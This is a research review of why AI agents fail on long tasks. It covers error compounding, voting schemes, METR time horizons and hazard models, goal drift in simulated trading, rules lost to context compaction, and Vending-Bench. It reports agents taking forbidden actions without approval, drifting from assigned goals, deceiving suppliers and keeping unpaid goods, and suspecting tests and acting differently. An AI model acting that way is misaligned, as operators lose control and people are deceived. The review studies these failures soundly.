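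For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three descriptions of how success falls with length: a geometric decline like $p^n$, a straight line, and a sudden drop. The geometric decline fitted best in 28 cases. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, despite the good fit. Old mistakes may explain some of that fall, since a wrong balance stays wrong until the agent corrects it, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error. The hidden-chain task offers another way to check whether $p$ was constant, because if it were, doubling the length of the task would square the success rate.

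| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight steps. The formula implies a success rate of about 76% at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse than the formula implies, succeeding in 27% of runs instead of 45%, although that gap could be chance because the percentages suggest only 15 runs per cell.

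Mittal also tested whether long conversation histories caused the decline. In one condition, the agent received one instruction per turn and could see its full history. In another, it had the same number of turns but saw only a shortened history and a record of the current state. Each doubling of the task length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about half with the shortened one. When the agent received all the instructions in a single turn, success started lower but fell about as steeply as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text.

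By contrast, Sinha and colleagues had found that their models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. Both results can be right. In the running-sum task, a model needs only the latest total, so removing older turns removes old errors without losing anything useful. Mittal suggests that agents with the shortened history lost earlier reasoning they relied on. They may also have lost the evidence they needed to notice a mistake in the record carried forward.

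All of Mittal's models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the smallest has about one billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined somewhat newer models, variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4, in more than 3,100 runs on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success again fell as the researchers combined more subtasks, but it tended to hold up at first and then drop sharply. The timing of the drop depended heavily on the type of task, and success on web tasks collapsed after the researchers added only a few subtasks.

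A sharp drop is hard to explain with a constant error rate. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to bad plans and forgotten constraints, which can affect a whole run. They also describe errors that spread unnoticed. In one database example, an agent builds an intermediate table and fails to exclude deleted records. Each later step may be correct, and nothing produces an error message, but every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high.

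### A million steps without an error

An agent built on an imperfect model can complete a million dependent steps, so length itself is not the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning.

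The system called the model separately for every move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the new position. The call included no earlier history, so a growing record of past mistakes could not influence the model. The system repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which were often signs of confused reasoning.

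If each vote is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct answer wins by a margin of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. If the system samples several answers for each move and accepts one only when it leads by three votes, the chance of any error in the whole solution falls to about 0.1%. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Voting acts like a very high repair rate because it corrects nearly all errors before the system acts on them.

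This is a favourable case because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and the current position contained everything the model needed. Most real tasks don't divide so neatly. The formula also requires the votes to be independent and more often right than wrong. In an initial test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move.

On another puzzle, voting failed after far fewer steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of $n$ pieces swap places along a line. The solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 195 for $n = 13$. Again the models received the strategy and made one move per call. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, often because they miscounted a long row of identical pieces. On such a move, voting favours the wrong answer. If the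 model is right only 30% of the time, requiring a three-vote margin reduces its chance of success to 7%. Each call received only the current position, so later calls could not correct the mistake. *LEAD* calls this the no-recovery bottleneck.

Their own method, LEAD, first has the model predict the next move several times independently. If the predictions disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the next move by a vote among these longer predictions. Looking ahead can expose a contradiction, and starting from a different position can avoid the mistake. GPT-5.2 got one of the hardest moves right only half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

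OpenAI's o4-mini solved none of the 195-move puzzles with voting alone and 76% with LEAD. That cost about 7 million tokens per puzzle instead of 1.5 million. GPT-5.2's results with voting alone show how little length explains:

| Moves required | GPT-5.2, voting alone | GPT-5.2, LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 288 | 96% | 100% |

The model failed every time at 255 moves and almost never at 288. Its success depended on whether the puzzle contained a position that it consistently misread.

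When agents work on files and websites, an error can persist both in the text the agent reads and in the environment it has changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both at intervals, so that an agent can return to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and harnesses, which fits the earlier finding that Kimi K2.6 achieved more by starting again than by continuing. However, the agent still has to notice the error before it can go back.

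Longer runs do much more harm when an agent's errors go unnoticed than when the agent can find and undo them. For example, if an agent repairing a program edits the wrong line and a test fails, a larger budget gives it time to correct the edit. But if it misunderstands what the program is supposed to do and no test catches the error, it can use the extra actions to write more code that depends on the mistake.

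## What mission-time models say about long runs

Reliability engineers define a system's mission time as the longest it can run with at least a chosen probability of no failure. An operator who can accept one failed run in five needs the 80% mission time, while one who can accept only one in a hundred needs the 99% mission time, which may be much shorter.

The calculation starts from the survival function $R(t)$, the chance that a run has had no failure by time $t$. In continuous time, the hazard rate is $h(t) = -R'(t)/R(t)$. If it has a constant value $\lambda$,

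$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t},$$

which is the $p^n$ formula in continuous time. Half of all runs have failed after $\ln 2/\lambda$, the half-life. With a half-life of 10 hours, the 80% mission time is 3.2 hours and the 99% mission time is 8.7 minutes.

Manufacturers often quote a mean time between failures, which is easy to mistake for a safe running time. With a constant hazard, the mean is $1/\lambda$, or 14.4 hours in this example, and only 37% of runs last that long.

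The hazard can also change during a run. The Weibull model allows for this with one extra parameter, the shape $\kappa$:

$$R(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\kappa}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\kappa-1}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls over time, as it does for new devices when the faulty ones break early. If $\kappa$ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for parts that wear out. At $\kappa = 1$ the hazard is constant. The three systems below all have a half-life of 10 hours:

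| Shape $\kappa$ | Hazard | 99% mission time | 80% mission time | Chance of lasting 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falling | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 35% |
| 1 | constant | 8.7 minutes | 3.2 hours | 25% |
| 1.5 | rising | 36 minutes | 4.7 hours | 14% |

The system with the falling hazard has the shortest 99% mission time but the longest mean time to failure, about 28 hours, because a few of its runs last a very long time. Neither the mean nor the half-life is enough to choose a safe running time.

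The shape also determines what a failure-free start implies about the rest of the run. If a run has lasted 10 hours without a failure, its chance of lasting another 10 is 70% with the falling hazard, 50% with the constant one and 28% with the rising one. Splitting a long job into several fresh runs may therefore help when the hazard rises, but when it falls, each fresh run would repeat the riskiest period.

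### METR's time horizons

Most of the debate about which shape fits AI agents relies on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

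A time horizon resembles a mission time, but it measures the length of a task, not of a run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also checks afterwards whether each agent had enough tokens, so the time-horizon curve is not meant to show the effect of a tight budget.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is now doubling every 3.6 months.

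For slightly older models, the fitted curves give both a 50% and an 80% horizon. METR uses the log-logistic curve

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Setting $S(t)=0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. The table applies this to curves that Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted to METR's public data, and adds the 80% horizon that a constant hazard would imply. Zhao's method differs somewhat from METR's, so these are not METR's official figures.

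| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 52 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 129 minutes | 331 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than three hours longer than GPT-5.3-Codex's, but their 80% horizons are almost the same. An operator who needs an 80% success rate would gain little from the longer 50% horizon.

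All of these estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026).

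The horizons also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

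METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The number of tasks needed is a serious obstacle, because an agent that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while ordinary work often requires context the agent lacks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one at 80% success. That ratio is rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a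 separate index of ability.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. This would make sense if long tasks were chains of subtasks, as in the $p^n$ formula. An agent's 50% horizon would then be its half-life, and its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. His exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic ones, with one parameter instead of two.

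Human success declined more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would therefore imply about 6% at 12 hours, but people still completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao's summary, the shape parameter $\kappa$ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Values below 1 appear to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

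Ord changed his mind because $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026), he concluded that agents do better than a constant hazard implies on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. He also pointed out that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so he called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

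Zhao accepts that success falls more slowly with task length than a single constant hazard would imply, but argues that this does not show that the hazard falls during any individual task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours. An agent then succeeds on 74% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 44% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length from four hours to eight would square the success rate, reducing it to 25%. It falls only to 44% because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at four hours and still completes most of the easy ones at eight. Fitting a single curve to these results would show the hazard falling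 from 0.36 per hour at the start to 0.02 at eight hours, though no task's own hazard changes.

Zhao proves a general version of this. Let $k$ be the shape of the hazard within each task, and $\kappa$ the shape of the curve across all tasks. If the hazard has the same shape within every task and the tasks differ only in difficulty, a curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from any $k$ at least as large as $\kappa$. Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard within each task ($k = 0.6$), a constant one ($k = 1$) or a rising one ($k = 2$). In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard but the difficulty varied, and the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53.

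### What repeated runs of the same task add

Running each task more than once can distinguish between these explanations. In the example, the agent completes half of the four-hour tasks, mostly the easy ones. If it attempts each task twice, it succeeds both times on 44% of them. If all the tasks were equally difficult, and success declined slowly only because the hazard fell during each task, it would succeed both times on 25%.

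The success rate for a single attempt at an eight-hour task is also 44%, because with a constant hazard, completing the same task twice carries the same risk as completing one task twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of a double-length task is safer than the first, so a single task would have to be more than twice as long to be as risky as two separate attempts. If the hazard rises, a task less than twice as long would be as risky.

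Zhao turns this into a measurement of $k$. Let a task of length $t$ and difficulty $Z$ have success probability $p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. If two attempts are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}.$$

Two successes at length $t$ are therefore exactly as likely as one success at length $2^{1/k}t$. This holds for every value of $Z$, so it also holds on average over any mixture of easy and hard tasks. The multiplier $2^{1/k}$ is 2 for a constant hazard ($k = 1$), 4 for $k = 0.5$ and about 1.4 for $k = 2$.

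METR normally runs each agent six times on each task, and it has published the individual results in two releases. The first contains 170 tasks and the second 228. Zhao estimated $1/k$ from both, where a value below 1 points to a rising hazard. Runs launched together might share a technical fault, which would make their results agree more often than they should, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. These are the batch-based results for the five models in the first release with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes:

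| Model | Estimate of $1/k$ | 95% interval | Length multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.375 | 0.198 to 0.762 | 1.30 |
| o3 | 0.388 | 0.172 to 0.763 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.304 | 0.124 to 0.535 | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.162 to 0.788 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.243 | 0.030 to 0.608 | 1.18 |

For GPT-5, requiring a second success lowered the success rate as much as making the tasks 23% longer. With a constant hazard, this requirement would have lowered the rate as much as doubling the tasks' length. All five intervals are below 1, which under Zhao's assumptions is evidence against both a constant hazard and one that falls throughout a task.

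The second release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten leading models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. Nine of the ten did when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would need. In the main analyses of the two releases, no model's interval was entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard, but many of the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

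The results depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. One is that different attempts at the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Comparing batches removes faults shared within a batch, but not faults that affect every batch. Restoring a constant hazard would require a leftover correlation between runs of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on which of the five models is considered. Zhao's check on the first release was too imprecise to rule out a correlation that large.

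The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's reasons for repeating or excluding runs must not distort that mix. For example, if METR had rerun difficult long tasks more often than others, the estimate of $k$ could be wrong. The estimates in the table also assume that success across all tasks follows a log-logistic curve.

Even if all of this holds, reading $k$ as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data cannot confirm this. Without that assumption, a $k$ above 1 only means that success rates fall more steeply with human task time than a constant hazard would predict. The agent might make more mistakes as it works, or longer tasks might require skills it lacked from the start.

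METR's description of GPT-5 makes the second possibility plausible. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always or never solved each task, two attempts would both succeed exactly as often as one. The length multiplier would be 1 and $k$ would be infinite, so Zhao's method would indicate an extremely steep rise in the hazard, even though the agent simply could or could not do each task.

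Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

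Experiments that score each step are better evidence about what happens during a task. In Mittal's experiments, accuracy fell during long runs. Zhao proposes a test that would connect the two kinds of evidence by making shorter versions of a long task that stop at earlier points, then running an agent several times on each version. If the hazard rises within the task, the agent should fail the full version more often than its results on the shorter versions would predict under a constant hazard. Researchers could also insert errors deliberately, as Sinha and colleagues did.

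### Why a time horizon does not set a step cap

An operator cannot convert a time horizon into a number of steps. METR notes that agents often write a whole program at once, while a person would build it gradually. One task that takes a person an hour may need only a few steps from an agent, while another may need a hundred because the agent must run a slow series of tests. For an agent with a one-hour horizon at 80% success, the two tasks could need very different step caps.

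The horizon also measures a different kind of failure from the one a safety limit should prevent. An agent that recognises it cannot do a task and stops safely counts as a failure on METR's curve, while one that completes the task but deletes another team's files along the way can count as a success. A mission time ends at the first failure, but an agent may later repair ordinary errors, so the measure is most useful for events the agent cannot undo.

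To estimate a mission time in steps, an operator would need to record the step of the first irreversible mistake in each run. Runs without one provide information only up to their last step, so a run that finished its task at step 40 is no evidence about step 100. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs go 100 steps without an irreversible mistake, the operator would need about 300 independent runs of that length with no such mistakes.

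Logs should separate tasks by type, because mixing easy and hard tasks will again make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose an operator sees that runs that survive 100 steps rarely cause damage afterwards, and doubles the step cap for every task. The surviving runs may mostly have been routine repairs. On an unfamiliar database migration, the agent's hazard at step 100 could be as high as at step 1, or higher.

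## How agents drift from their goal and constraints

An agent can carry out every step competently and still do the wrong thing. For example, an operator might tell a programming agent to repair one test and leave the other modules alone. If the agent then rewrites one of those modules, each edit may still work. Unlike a faulty edit, this kind of drift makes no test fail, so nothing prompts the agent to undo the change.

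Chen and colleagues use "coherence" for the opposite of drift, when an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of its goal and plan. They also distinguish between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once (its context window), and the information a system keeps between steps. Drift could depend on any of these, or on pressure from the people and events an agent meets during a run.

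### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, assigned a goal such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Some stocks suited that goal and others a rival one, such as profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was pursuing. The simulation ran in quarters, each usually containing several steps.

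In one version, the agent faced pressure from emails and news articles to adopt the rival goal for 30 quarters, but was never ordered to switch. In another, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size.

The researchers scored drift through action and through inaction. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its assigned goal, and $\psi$ the share of the final portfolio that suits the temporary goal instead. With $b$ for a baseline run and $e$ for the test run, the scores are

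$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

An agent that invests 90% of its budget as instructed in the baseline run and 65% in the test run has an action score of 0.25. Scores cannot be negative, so chance differences between paired runs make the average score positive even when there is no drift. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected score is about 0.04. Very small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

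The scores under pressure were far larger. When the system prompt only stated the goal, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt telling the agent to ignore the rival goal completely nearly eliminated the drift.

The forceful prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to return from a temporary goal. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action, because agents often resumed buying the right stocks without selling the wrong ones. A programming agent might similarly return to its main job but leave a temporary change in place.

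A longer temporary phase might increase drift because it puts more text between the original instruction and the decision, or because it gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing the other goal. To separate these explanations, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, and it barely grew with the amount of filler.

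They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were copying patterns in their own history. However, an agent that replies with nonsense makes no trades and so automatically gets the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that models copy past behaviour, but not that they adopt the goal behind it. The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to be the most affected in this test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The result does fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

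### Taking over a run that has already drifted

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without extended reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters of pressure.

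Their score describes the current state of the fund, so an agent that recovers can return to zero:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{B_{\text{assigned}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

Here $B_{\text{assigned}}$ and $B_{\text{rival}}$ are the amounts invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal and the rival goal. The score is 0 when all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 when it all serves the rival. Uninvested money counts as half drift.

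The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them manage the fund for the next 10 quarters. Many of them continued the drift.

| Record left by GPT-4o-mini | Models that consistently returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| 16 quarters on a temporary goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
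| 32 quarters on a temporary goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 |

After the pressured run, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved the fund further from its assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not fully carry it out. After the 32-quarter phase, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Unclear instructions may have caused some of these failures. For example, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently from the pressured run only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

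An agent's own record of past actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. Claude usually switched when reasoning was enabled. The simulated messages at this stage also pushed the agents towards profit, so the record was not the only influence.

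These experiments show that inherited drift can happen, but not how common it is. For the test under pressure, the researchers chose one run because it had drifted, and a newer model working alone would be unlikely to produce such a record. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over a pressured run. Still, the results are a reason for caution when a cheap model starts a long job and a stronger one finishes it. The stronger model may do better if it is given the task and the current files rather than the full history.

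### When a summary leaves out the rules

Long runs often produce more text than a model can read at once. Many harnesses therefore use context compaction, which replaces older messages with a short summary. A summary written to help the agent continue usually records what it has done and what remains, but it is easy to leave out a rule that forbids something, because the task still makes sense without it.

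*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this leads to a violation. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, did some routine work, and later received a request that would break the rule. For example, a company policy might forbid emailing outside addresses, and a user might later ask the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction, 30% did. Without any rule, the figure was 47%, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

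The summaries in this test were deliberately short. When Chen cut their maximum length from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The rate also varied by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

The most important factor was whether the rule survived compaction. In 81 episodes that three other models graded by majority vote, agents never broke the rule in the 18 where it survived, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it did not. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, and it never broke the rule. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero. This excludes length as the cause only for fairly short histories, and many agents work with far longer ones.

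The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Compaction affected company-specific rules the most, raising violations by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's personal data. Models often refuse to break such norms even without a written rule.

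Longer runs may need several compactions, and Chen found that the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. If each round caused 30% of the agents still following the rule to break it, $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ would have broken it after four rounds. The match may be partly luck, because the 30% and 78% figures may cover different mixes of models and tasks.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens once a rule is gone. The researchers placed five models in simulated workplaces where the agent had a legitimate task and a permitted way to finish it. Partway through some runs, a forbidden action also became available. For example, an agent preparing to restore an older version of a program could do so immediately instead of waiting for the release owner's approval. The researchers counted a run as a loss of control only if the agent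 caused an out-of-scope effect, not if it merely considered the action.

In the first 1,200 runs, they varied whether the history kept the rules and whether a forbidden action was possible:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

They then tested ten new workplaces with urgent tasks and a forbidden action always available. Agents lost control in 62% of runs without the rules and in none with them. In the four workplaces with the highest rates, the researchers also tested a compacted history that kept the rules. Agents there lost control in 87% of runs when the compacted history omitted the rules, and in none when they had either the full history or the compacted one that kept the rules.

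Neither figure measures how often deployed agents lose control. Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, whereas real summaries omit them only some of the time. "Loss of control" is also a debatable name for what an uninformed agent does, since an agent that no longer has the rule about approval may be following its remaining instructions faithfully. The damage to the operator is the same, but the harness is at fault, and a better-behaved model might not prevent it.

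The remedy is fairly simple for rules that an operator can state explicitly. Chen's harness kept each rule outside the summary and inserted it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests, so the repeated rules did not make them overcautious. But keeping a rule in context does not guarantee that an agent obeys it, as the 9.3% in the table shows.

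### Sudden collapse in a simulated business

Some long runs fail abruptly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering stock, setting prices and collecting money. They started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model had some runs that derailed, and the agents rarely recovered.

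Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent believed that its orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business, and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent stopped trying to run the business after an ordinary error about a delivery, so an error can also lead to drift.

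Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when these collapses happened and when the context window filled. This evidence does not fully support their conclusion that memory limits were not the cause. In most of their experiments, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens. Once that window filled, the harness kept removing older messages, so an important fact could disappear at any later point in the run. The agent could save notes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them back.

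Newer agents can run the business for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no signs of deterioration. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Part of the improvement comes from the new benchmark's clearer scoring and better tools for notes and reminders, though its dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries make the business harder to run.

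An agent can behave badly without drifting from its goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which earned an average of $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for. The instructions told agents that only their final bank balance would count, so they were still pursuing their assigned goal when they acted dishonestly.

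An agent can score poorly without collapsing. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after repeatedly suspecting that it was being tested. It placed small orders and missed out on wholesale prices.

### Steps, context and pressure

The contents of an agent's context have the clearest effect on drift. In the trading experiment, filler text had little effect, but a record of past drift changed the behaviour of models that had otherwise kept to their goal. Removing a rule had an even larger effect, and restoring it reversed the change while the task and available actions stayed the same.

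Pressure matters less for newer models, but its effect depends on what else is in the context. In the first experiment by Ying and colleagues, urgency raised the overall rate of lost control by only 3.2 percentage points, but that average includes runs in which no forbidden action was possible. When one was possible and the rules were missing from the context, urgency raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. When the rules were present, the published totals imply a rise from 8.7% to 10.0%, which could easily be chance.

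The number of steps probably matters mainly because it changes what is in the context. Each step adds to the record that an agent may copy, and enough steps trigger another compaction, which removes some of that record. None of these experiments raised only the step cap, so they don't show how much drift each extra step causes. Mittal's tests pointed to the number of steps rather than the length of the text, but they measured accuracy, not whether agents kept to their goal.

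Better training may delay an agent's drift from its instructions, even when the harness and the length of the run stay the same. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training one of them to remember kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures and does not separate forgetting from compaction.

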